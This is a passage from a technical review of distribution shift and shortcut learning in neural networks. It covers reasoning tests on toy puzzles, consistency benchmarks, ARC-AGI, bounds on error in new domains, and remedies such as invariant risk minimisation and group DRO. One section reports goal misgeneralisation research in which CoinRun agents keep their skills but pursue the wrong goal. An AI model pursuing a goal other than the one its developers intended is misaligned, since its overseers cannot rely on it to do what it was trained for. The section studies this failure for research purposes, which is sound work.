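Researchers can get around the secrecy about training data by training a model from scratch on data they made themselves. Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raises accuracy on many tasks. They tested whether the steps reflect a general method or only resemble the steps in the training data.

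Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on puzzles with short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so LAMP becomes YNZC. Another moves the letters round in a circle, so LAMP becomes PLAM. Each example applied two operations in a row and spelt out the result in between. The networks got the whole chain right every time when tested on a pairing from their training data. In another run, the training data contained three of the four possible pairings, and the test used the fourth, the alphabet operation applied twice. The training data had included that operation in both positions, but the networks got only 0.01% of the chains right. They also failed on strings of a new length. A little further training on the new pairing fixed the failure on that pairing, which the researchers took as a sign that it had widened the training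 distribution without teaching the networks a general rule.

The main strength of this design is that we know exactly what was in the models' training data. But the networks are tiny and their training data is narrow. Training on only three pairings of two operations does little to teach a network that operations can be combined freely. The CLIP models of Kempf and colleagues did better on an unseen style when their training data contained more styles, and a large language model's training data covers far more than two operations. The contest problems also suggest caution about generalizing from small models, because the disguises that halved Nemotron-7B's accuracy hardly affected GPT-5.4. That comparison is loose, since the two models differ in much besides size.

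The letter puzzles show that a network can write fluent, correct-looking steps without having a method that works on unfamiliar inputs. Finding out whether a particular large model has such a method requires testing that model.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An average score can hide the fact that a model sometimes fails for no visible reason on a simple problem it usually solves. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) set out to measure this inconsistency in 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its 544 questions are meant to be easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

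The strictest score requires a model to get all four questions in a family right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers. If c of the six answers to a question were right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

and multiplying this over the four questions gives the score for the family. It is a harsh measure. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has 83% accuracy on it, but a chance of only 5/15, or 33%, of four right answers in a row.

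| Model | One answer to one question | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions it misses nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only on some tries.

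Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, so the models mostly don't lack the skill being tested. They fail because of something about the particular variant, and often several companies' models fail on the same one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions got 11 wrong answers in total. In Recht and colleagues' model of image tests, too, the same images are hard for every network.

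About 8% of the wrong answers were clearly failures on unfamiliar inputs, in the sense that a learnt pattern no longer fit. In these, the model solved the well-known version of a riddle whose key condition had changed, or accepted a false premise. But 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Extra reasoning hardly helped with those. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

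The exam is also weak evidence of how often models fail in daily use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong. People also made mistakes on the questions described as "easy for people". A family was kept if at least three of four people had solved its original question. On the originals that survived, people working without a calculator were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' score on a single try. Nobody asked the same people to answer the variants or to repeat the exercise. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all four of four such questions right about 68% of the time, so it is unclear whether people would be any more consistent than the models.

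### New puzzles and open problems

ARC-AGI-2 comes closer to testing new kinds of problem. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the left grid into the right one, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border. No two tasks share a rule, and at least two members of the public solved each task. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in the benchmark's May 2025 paper. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% by the end of that year. It reached 54% inside a harness, the software around a model, that made it check and revise its answers. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

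The 3% score in 2025 was not a fixed limit of language models, since scores rose far above it within eighteen months. It is less clear what the rise shows about unfamiliar problems. The test tasks are not public, so a model can't recite their solutions, but they resemble the public practice tasks, which gives a great advantage to a model that has trained on many such puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3, their prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and never mentioned colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which is the code that ARC uses. They concluded that ARC data was well represented in its training, but could not say how much this had raised the score. The 95.8% is therefore good evidence that a model can find new rules in a familiar format, but weaker evidence that it can do so in unfamiliar formats, such as the interactive games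 of the next version, ARC-AGI-3.

No training data contains a solution to an open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Kelly and colleagues mention the proof at the start of their paper, along with OpenAI's formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

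Such a proof rules out the simplest explanation of a high score, which is that the model had seen the answer. The computer check also rules out an error that merely sounds convincing. The proof may well recombine steps from published mathematics, as human proofs do. But if "in-distribution" covers everything that can be built from known steps, the claim that networks fail outside their training distribution excludes very little. Under any narrower definition, the proof is strong evidence against the strong form of the claim.

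This success does not show how reliable the model is, because failed attempts mostly go unpublished and a mathematician guided the approach, though by Alpöge's account Claude was far ahead towards the end. Mathematics also suits these models unusually well. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues argued that AI can reliably automate a task when the training data cover the subject and the answers can be checked, and mathematics in Lean meets both conditions. A model searching for a proof can fail many times and keep the one attempt that passes, but no such check catches a miscount when it counts the mugs in a picture.

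## Why does training favour patterns that later break?

Empirical risk minimisation favours whatever predicts the answer in the training data. If the best available predictor is a shortcut, a model can learn it even when the training procedure works correctly.

### When the shortcut is the better predictor

Suppose the right answer is yes in half of all cases and no in the rest, and a model sees two clues that each point to yes or no. One is a core feature, meaning a pattern that holds in every domain, and it is right in 80% of cases in each. The other is a shortcut that is right in 95% of the training cases but only 10% of cases in a later domain. The clues are independent given the answer, so whether one is wrong has no bearing on whether the other is.

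The best predictor for the training data weights each clue by its log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more often it is right than wrong:

$$w_{\text{core}} = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.39 \qquad w_{\text{shortcut}} = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94$$

The predictor adds the weight of each clue for yes, subtracts the weight of each clue for no, and answers yes if the total is positive. The shortcut's weight of 2.94 is larger than the other clue's 1.39, so the predictor follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. This is the right policy in training, where the clues disagree in 23% of cases and the shortcut is right in 83% of those.

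The predictor is therefore 95% accurate in training and on held-out cases from the same source, but 10% accurate in the later domain. A predictor using only the core feature would have been 80% accurate in both domains, but ordinary training would not produce it, because it is 15 points less accurate on the training data.

Adding training data from the later domain would help, but it would take a fair amount, because the shortcut's overall accuracy drops below 80% only once more than about 18% of the training cases come from that domain.

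### Where shortcuts come from

Many shortcuts come from a confounder. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. The hospitals differed in their markers and in how common pneumonia was, so the markers predicted the disease.

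*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a network that relied on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that isn't in the photographs, so the best predictor on those photographs has to use the ink. But the ink is useless when the network is supposed to help make the diagnosis before anyone has marked the lesion.

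Selection can also create a shortcut. A restaurant in a bad location survives only if the food is good, so among restaurants that have lasted ten years, a bad location predicts good food. The pattern fails for restaurants that opened last week, because the bad ones have not had time to close.

### Simple features first

Networks can also rely on a shortcut that predicts only as well as the core feature, or less well, if the shortcut is simpler. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

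Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained four standard image networks on stacked pairs of small pictures. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either picture was enough to tell the classes apart. All four networks learnt to use the digit and ignore the vehicle. Swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their answers, although one of the four scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

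They then made the simple feature less predictive than the others. High values meant yes and low values meant no, and this rule was right 95% of the time. Each of the other features predicted the answer perfectly, but its range was split into seven bands that alternated between yes and no. Small networks relied on the simple feature and got stuck at about 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learnt the bands from the same number of examples and scored 100%, so they had not been held back by too little data or by their size.

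These data sets are artificial, and the result for the stacked pictures may be less absolute than it looked. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports finding networks that do attend to the vehicles. Its method treats the top-ranked components of what a network learns as the network's most important features. However, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar bias on images where texture matters. Networks learnt from a few coarse patterns although the fine detail predicted the answer better.

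A preference for simplicity is often sensible when data are scarce. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest description of the training answers. The length to minimise is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model p, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that p's imperfect predictions cost. Some invented figures show how the best choice depends on N.

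| What the model uses | L, in bits | D, in bits per example | Shortest description when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.3 | below 4,500 |
| Core feature | 1,000 | 0.1 | 4,500 to 40,000 |
| Every cue, including signs of which domain a case comes from | 5,000 | 0 | above 40,000 |

As the amount of training data grows, the learner moves from the shortcut to the core feature, and later to details that may be irrelevant in a new domain. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the networks switched features in the predicted order. But the learner switches to the core feature only if that feature predicts better than the shortcut. In the example with 95% and 80%, it never switches, however large N becomes.

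### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, like the four rules that fitted the lamp's log. They illustrate this with an epidemic. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how many people a patient infects per day and D is how many days the infection lasts. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 and a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 both give a rate of 0.3, so they fit the early cases equally well. But the standard equations predict that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values and 40% with the second.

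To look for underspecification in real networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On ImageNet the copies scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's ImageNet score was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated photographs.

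They did the same with BERT, an early language model, training 100 versions to rate how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well. The researchers then measured whether each version rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as closer to the same sentence about a woman or about a man. Across professions, this preference correlated with the share of workers who are women, at 0.3 in some versions and 0.7 in others. So the seed affected how much a model relied on a gender stereotype, and the standard test could not show it.

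Underspecification differs from the example with 95% and 80%, where the training data have a single best predictor and two well-trained networks should fail in the same way. When a problem is underspecified, one of the models that training could return may be good, but a held-out test from the old domain cannot distinguish it from the others.

### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much error a shift can cause. Call the old domain S and the new one T, and let H be the family of predictors a learner can choose from. For every predictor h in H,

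$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S, T) + \lambda$$

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are h's error rates in the new and the old domain. Ordinary training reduces only ε_S(h).
- The middle term is a distance between the domains. Take any two predictors in H and compare how often they disagree in the old domain with how often they disagree in the new one. The term is the largest such change for any pair. Estimating it takes only unlabelled cases, at the price of an extra margin that shrinks as their number grows.
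- λ is the error of the best joint predictor, the one in H whose errors in the two domains have the smallest sum. If λ is large, no predictor in H does well in both.

In the two-clue example, H contains every rule that uses the clues. The shortcut's error in training is 0.05. The clues disagree in 23% of cases in training and 74% in the new domain, so the distance is 0.51. The best joint predictor is the core feature alone, which is wrong 20% of the time in each domain, so λ is 0.40. The bound is 0.05 + 0.51 + 0.40 = 0.96, and the shortcut's actual error in the new domain is 0.90.

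The bound is close here, but it doesn't help choose a predictor. For the core feature it comes to 0.20 + 0.51 + 0.40 = 1.11, which guarantees nothing, although the core feature's actual error is only 0.20. A learner that picked the predictor with the lowest bound would pick the shortcut. Calculating λ also requires labelled cases from the new domain, which are usually missing.

### The agent that ran past the coin

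The shortcut an agent learns can be a goal. In CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the left of a level with obstacles ahead, and the only source of reward is a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on many such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

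They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one it was trained on. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going for the coin and going right earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

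The goal "reach the end wall" would also have fitted the training levels. To check whether the agent had learnt this goal, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent kept running through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it and the part that chooses actions had apparently learnt different shortcuts from the same levels.

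Scores alone can make this failure look like partial success. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only be because the first agent was better at dodging monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. This is far less than the 18% needed in the example with two clues, probably because the two goals in CoinRun fit the original training levels equally well, so even a few levels with a moved coin favour the agent that goes for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins throughout the rightmost fifth of the level learnt to find them anywhere.

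It is harder to predict which goal an agent will learn when several fit its training. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They also found that goals learned in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage rewarded something else.

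### Is the shortcut the correct inference?

One could object that this needs no explanation, because the training data support the shortcut and any learner with only those data would fail too. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) argues, for example, that a network that recognises cows only on meadows is perfectly adapted to its task if that task was to classify cows on meadows.

The objection is correct for the example with 95% and 80%. A statistician given the same two columns of clues, and no hint of where they came from, would also follow the shortcut. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed without labelled examples from the new domain, even if the inputs are similar and the right answers don't change. In one of their cases, evenly spaced points along a line are alternately labelled no and yes.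 The training data contain only the no points, and the new domain contains only the yes points. The two sets are very close together, and the right answer for any given point never changes, but a learner that has seen only no will get every new point wrong.

In CoinRun, the training levels supported going right and going for the coin equally well, so the agent's preference for going right came from its inductive biases. A person would probably guess that the coin mattered, using knowledge of other games that the agent did not have.

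The objection is not the whole explanation, because networks can rely on a shortcut more than the best predictor does. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, using artificial data for which they could calculate the best predictor. The core feature was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was less reliable but easier to extract, because its signal was much larger. One hidden layer was enough to cause the over-reliance, and deeper networks relied on the shortcut even more. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were nearly unbiased, so the data contained the information needed to do better. In an image version, a network favoured the larger of two coloured shapes even when its colour was the less reliable clue. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which fill much of a photograph.

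Hermann and colleagues conclude that a tendency to rely on shortcuts is a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear networks. This seems to favour the strong form of the claim. Size alone doesn't seem to remove the tendency. In *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026), even large pretrained audio models lost accuracy when the background sounds changed. However, those models learned each class from only one or five recordings, and a single recording of a cough over church bells doesn't show which of the two sounds is the class.

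The strength of the tendency also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes a network's numbers. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied this rate in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In their main artificial tests, the core feature predicted the training answers perfectly and the shortcut did not, so the best predictor did not need the shortcut. Networks trained at low rates still relied on it. Training the same networks on the same data at higher rates made them rely on it less and score better once it stopped working. Raising the learning rate is not a dependable cure, since Shah and colleagues had also searched over learning rates on their banded data, and their networks still followed the simple feature.

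## Which remedies for distribution shift work?

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed in a new domain without labelled examples from it. A remedy can still work if it adds knowledge that the training data lack, such as a record of which domain each example came from, some inputs from the new domain, or an assumption about what stays the same. The results below depend mostly on whether that knowledge was available and correct.

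### One classifier for every training domain

Invariant risk minimisation, a method from 2019, needs training data from several domains and a record of which example came from which. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Training then has to solve

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\tilde w} R^e(\tilde w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

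where R^e is the risk in domain e. The condition requires a single classifier that is optimal in every training domain at once.

Log-odds weights show why this removes a shortcut. Suppose a core feature is right in 80% of cases in every domain, while a shortcut is right in 70% of cases in one training domain and 90% in another. The best weight for the core feature is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in both domains. The best weight for the shortcut is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the first and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No classifier that uses the shortcut can be optimal in both, so Φ has to leave it out. Ordinary training pools the domains. If they are equally large, the shortcut is right 80% of the time in the pooled data and gets the same weight as the core feature.

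The exact problem is too hard to solve for a neural network, so practitioners add a penalty to ordinary training instead:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here Φ produces the model's scores, and w is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies them. If scaling the scores up or down would lower the error in some domain, the derivative for that domain isn't zero and the penalty grows. The setting λ determines the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

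For some years the method had a poor record. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a suite of image tests for comparing such methods under the same tuning rules. None consistently beat ordinary training tuned with equal care. The tuning rules matter because a researcher who picks λ by checking accuracy in the new domain has already used labelled data from it.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that the special methods disappointed because the theorems behind them assume many varied training domains, or some knowledge of the new one. With only a few domains, a method that makes the features look alike across all of them may also delete information needed for the right answer. They note that methods that average the predictions of several networks, or a single network's weights from different points in training, do beat ordinary training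 by a large margin.

More recent results are much more favourable to invariant risk minimisation. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) created a shortcut in each of book reviews, news articles and film plots by three mechanisms. In the first, the right answer determined which extra word they inserted. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the answer and the inserted word. In the third, they selected examples so that some feature of the text correlated with the answer. Every shortcut was stronger in one training domain than in the other, and the final test reversed it.

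In all nine combinations, invariant risk minimisation scored lower than ordinary training in-distribution, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and higher on the inverted test, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The smallest loss and the largest gain both came from film plots with words that depended on the answer. There, ordinary training scored 81.2% in-distribution and 14.7% on the inverted test, while invariant risk minimisation scored 79.0% and 72.8%.

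Another test used a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession. The model read short biographies and had to decide which of two professions each person had, one mostly male and the other mostly female. Gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other, and the test data reversed this pattern. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with invariant risk minimisation. For attorneys and paralegals, however, it rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is no better than guessing.

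A shortcut with some meaning of its own was harder to remove. In film reviews that usually paired Morgan Freeman's name with praise and Adam Sandler's with criticism, a moderate penalty raised accuracy on the shifted test only from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times larger helped more on reviews with a misleading name, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

These results are compatible with DomainBed's, because Grunenwald and colleagues knew what the shortcut was and built training domains in which its strength varied. The penalty can't detect a shortcut that is equally strong in both domains. They cite an earlier study in which the method helped little when the domains were natural genres of text, and more when researchers built the domains to differ in a known bias. They also trained only a single layer on top of a fixed language model, whereas large networks can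 satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut. The method therefore suits someone who suspects a particular shortcut and has data in which its strength varies.

### The worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training examples into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ R_g(f)$$

A group is usually one answer combined with one value of the shortcut, such as "tumour, slide from hospital A". In the example with a 95% shortcut and an 80% core feature, the simplest grouping is by whether the shortcut is right. A predictor that follows the shortcut is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while one that follows the core feature is wrong in 20% of each. This objective selects the core-feature predictor because its worst-group error is 20% instead of 100%, even though its average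 accuracy on the training data is 15 points lower. In practice the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high.

The method needs someone to label every training example with its group. It also has trouble with very small groups, because a large network can memorise the few examples in the rarest one. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the objective has almost nothing left to reduce. Users therefore combine the method with strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit its training data.

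Retraining only the last layer takes less compute than retraining the whole network. One keeps the other layers fixed and retrains the last one on a small set with equally many examples from each group, so the size of the set is limited by the rarest group. The method assumes that an ordinary network has learnt the core feature as well as the shortcut, and that only its last layer weights them badly.

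Delzer and Bender tested both methods under hard conditions, with only eight training images in each rare group for most of their data sets. In one version of the Camelyon17 tissue slides, the colour differences between hospitals were almost enough to predict the label. Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy there from 9.2% to 53.9%, and last-layer retraining raised it to 23.0%. On photographs of faces with a watermark as the shortcut, group DRO lowered the worst group's accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. Last-layer retraining did much better on a medical data set with 93 images in its smallest group, where it raised average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 82.7%. It works best on images that the network has not yet seen, but here it had to reuse training images, so these results probably understate how well it can work.

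The method that did best in this study adds altered images to the training data. Software changes an image just enough to change the network's answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its old label. In the study, a network trained on balanced data did the expert's job. The method gave the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine settings, but no gain on another version of the tissue slides. Bender is one of the method's inventors.

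It was also hard to choose a method's settings, because the data set aside for tuning often held only two images from each rare group.

### The dispute over causal features

One possible remedy for shortcuts is to give the model only the causes of what it has to predict. In theory, this works when the inputs include every direct cause of the answer and the mechanism that leads from these causes to the answer is the same in every domain. That relation then stays the same however much the inputs shift, and the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error of all predictors. A related theorem is that an agent able to adapt to enough shifts must have learnt a causal model.

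Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 tabular tasks, such as predicting diabetes, income or voting. They used published research to sort each task's inputs into lists by their causal relationship to the outcome. For diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causal, obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can cause weight gain, and high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different lists and tested them in new domains.

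Models that used every available feature had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Restricting models to causal features did not make them more stable. Their accuracy dropped significantly more between domains in seven tasks, and in seven tasks they often did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone. Adding features that are effects of the answer, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks that had them. Specialised causal methods, including invariant risk minimisation, never beat ordinary training on the wider set of causal features in the eight tasks where they could run.

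Nastl and Hardt doubt that the theory's assumptions hold in data like these, though they do not dispute the theory itself. They also suggest why using all the features could work. If two domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best predictor for one is also the best for the other.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tasks violated the theory's assumptions. They looked at charts from the original paper's appendix for three of the data sets where causal features had done worst. Many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race for predicting income, were the ones whose relation to the answer changed most between domains. Either the labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders. The relation between many non-causal features and the answer hardly changed, so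 a model that used them had reliable extra information.

They added a simulation in which the answer is

$$y = ax + s\,(b\cdot r) + \text{noise}$$

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training. With s still at 1 in the test, the model that used everything won. With s at −1, so that the relation to r was reversed, the model that used only x won. They tried only those two values, but if x and r are independent, one can work out where the balance tips. The full model's extra error is proportional to (1 − s)² and the causal model's to s², so the full model wins whenever s is above ½. The other features are worth using as long as they keep more than half of their old effect.

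Both sides agree that the assumptions failed on these tasks, but they disagree about whether the causal approach or the choice of features was at fault. Machlanski and colleagues would have checked the features for stability before calling them causal. That check needs at least two training domains, and only half of the tasks had enough data for it. On the other tasks, it would have required data from the test domain. The features in the study were chosen from expert knowledge, as a careful practitioner would choose them, and the original result still holds for that practitioner.

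*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) attributes the result to shifts in hidden confounders. Suppose larger flats cost more within every town, but the towns with the largest flats are unpopular and cheap. A model trained on all the towns without data on their popularity learns that larger flats cost less. The number of cafés nearby may not affect rents, but it indicates how popular the town is, so adding it helps the model estimate the effect of size correctly. A model restricted to causes could not use it. In a simulation of this kind, invariant risk minimisation and group DRO also got the direction of the effect wrong.

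Their central formula is

$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\Phi;Y\mid E) - I(\Phi;Y\mid \hat Y)$$

where I measures shared information, Y is the answer, Ŷ the prediction, Φ the features and E the domain. The first term on the right is what the features reveal about the answer once the domain is known, and the second is the part of the features' information that the prediction fails to use. They conclude that a model should learn relations specific to each domain, not only those that all domains share. However, the formula is exact only if the features are equally informative whether or not the domain is known, and a hidden confounder does not ensure that.

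The evidence that hidden confounders explain the real data is also weak. Reddy and colleagues found covariate, label and concept shift together in eight data sets and took this as a sign of hidden confounding, but other causes, such as a change in food stamp rules, could contribute to the same mixture. In the 2025 preprint, seven of the eight estimates of concept shift lie between 1.9 and 2.1, above the maximum of one bit of information about a yes-or-no answer.

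The accuracy figures are more useful for seeing which features made the difference. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, averaged 69.9% in new domains with the strict causal list, 76.7% with the arguably causal list and 77.0% with all features. A neural network averaged 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from widening a causal list that was too short. For hospital mortality, the strict list contained only 5 of 7,491 features.

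In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), a network designed to use only direct causes predicted outcomes better in new groups of intensive care patients when it received all the variables than when it received only those causes.

Causal knowledge can still help somebody who has a few labelled examples from the new domain. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this for linear models. Causal knowledge provides a list of candidate models, each using a different set of features, and the labelled examples are used to choose among them. If the best candidate's error in the new domain is lower than the next one's by Δ, choosing correctly takes a number of examples proportional to 1/Δ, and no algorithm can do it reliably with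 fewer. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on those examples may take a number proportional to 1/Δ². Causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large, because Δ is then usually large too. When Δ is tiny, the choice is unreliable, but a wrong choice adds little error.

On current evidence, someone building a tabular model should start with all the features and remove one only if there is a specific reason to expect its relation to the target to weaken badly or reverse.

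### More varied training data

CLIP's robustness came from its training data, and we could have identified the true rule from the lamp's log if it had also included cases with each switch up alone. Vuong and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training is enough if the training domains together contain every combination of core and incidental features and the model is optimal in each domain. The proof assumes unlimited data from each domain.

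Covering every combination is difficult. Ten incidental features with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and each combination has to occur with every value of the core features. When some are missing, a model can fail on them, as Kempf and colleagues' model did on doodles of categories it had seen only in other styles. More data is still the most dependable remedy for variations that people have thought of and can collect examples of.

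### Adjusting to unlabelled inputs

Inputs from the new domain are often easy to get even when nobody has labelled them. In the simplest case, label shift, they are enough to correct the model exactly. If π is how common a disease was in training and π′ is how common it is now, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose flu caused 30% of coughs in the winter training data but causes 3% in July. If the program gives a July patient a 60% chance of flu, the true chance is about 10%. The clinic can estimate the July flu rate from how often the program diagnoses flu that month and from its known error rates, without labelling any July patients.

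Under other shifts, using unlabelled inputs can make performance worse. A common approach trains the network until its features have the same distribution in both domains. If the domains differ mainly in a shortcut, this can match the wrong features. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared such methods on Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird, and CelebA, where a person's gender is a shortcut for hair colour. They left out one rare group from the training data, such as birds on an unusual background, and used it as the new domain. On the missing Waterbirds group, ordinary training scored 48.4% and DANN, a well-known alignment method, scored 35.8%.

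Their own method draws ten random subsets of the training data, fits a simple classifier to each, and predicts labels for the new images with a weighted mixture of these classifiers. It then trains the final model to perform well under the least favourable mixture and under small changes to the images' features. Accuracy rose from 48.4% to 87.3% on Waterbirds, using only 56 unlabelled images, and from 35.5% to 85.0% on CelebA. On coloured digits it rose only from 0.9% to 7.5%.

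The researchers had tuned the method on ten labelled examples per class from the new domain. Without those examples, it reached 83.3% and 76.0%, still far above ordinary training. A more serious problem is that every image in the missing group has the same right answer, because each group combines one answer with one background or gender. A model could therefore score well on this group just by giving that answer more often, so accuracy on this group alone doesn't show whether the model got better at the task.

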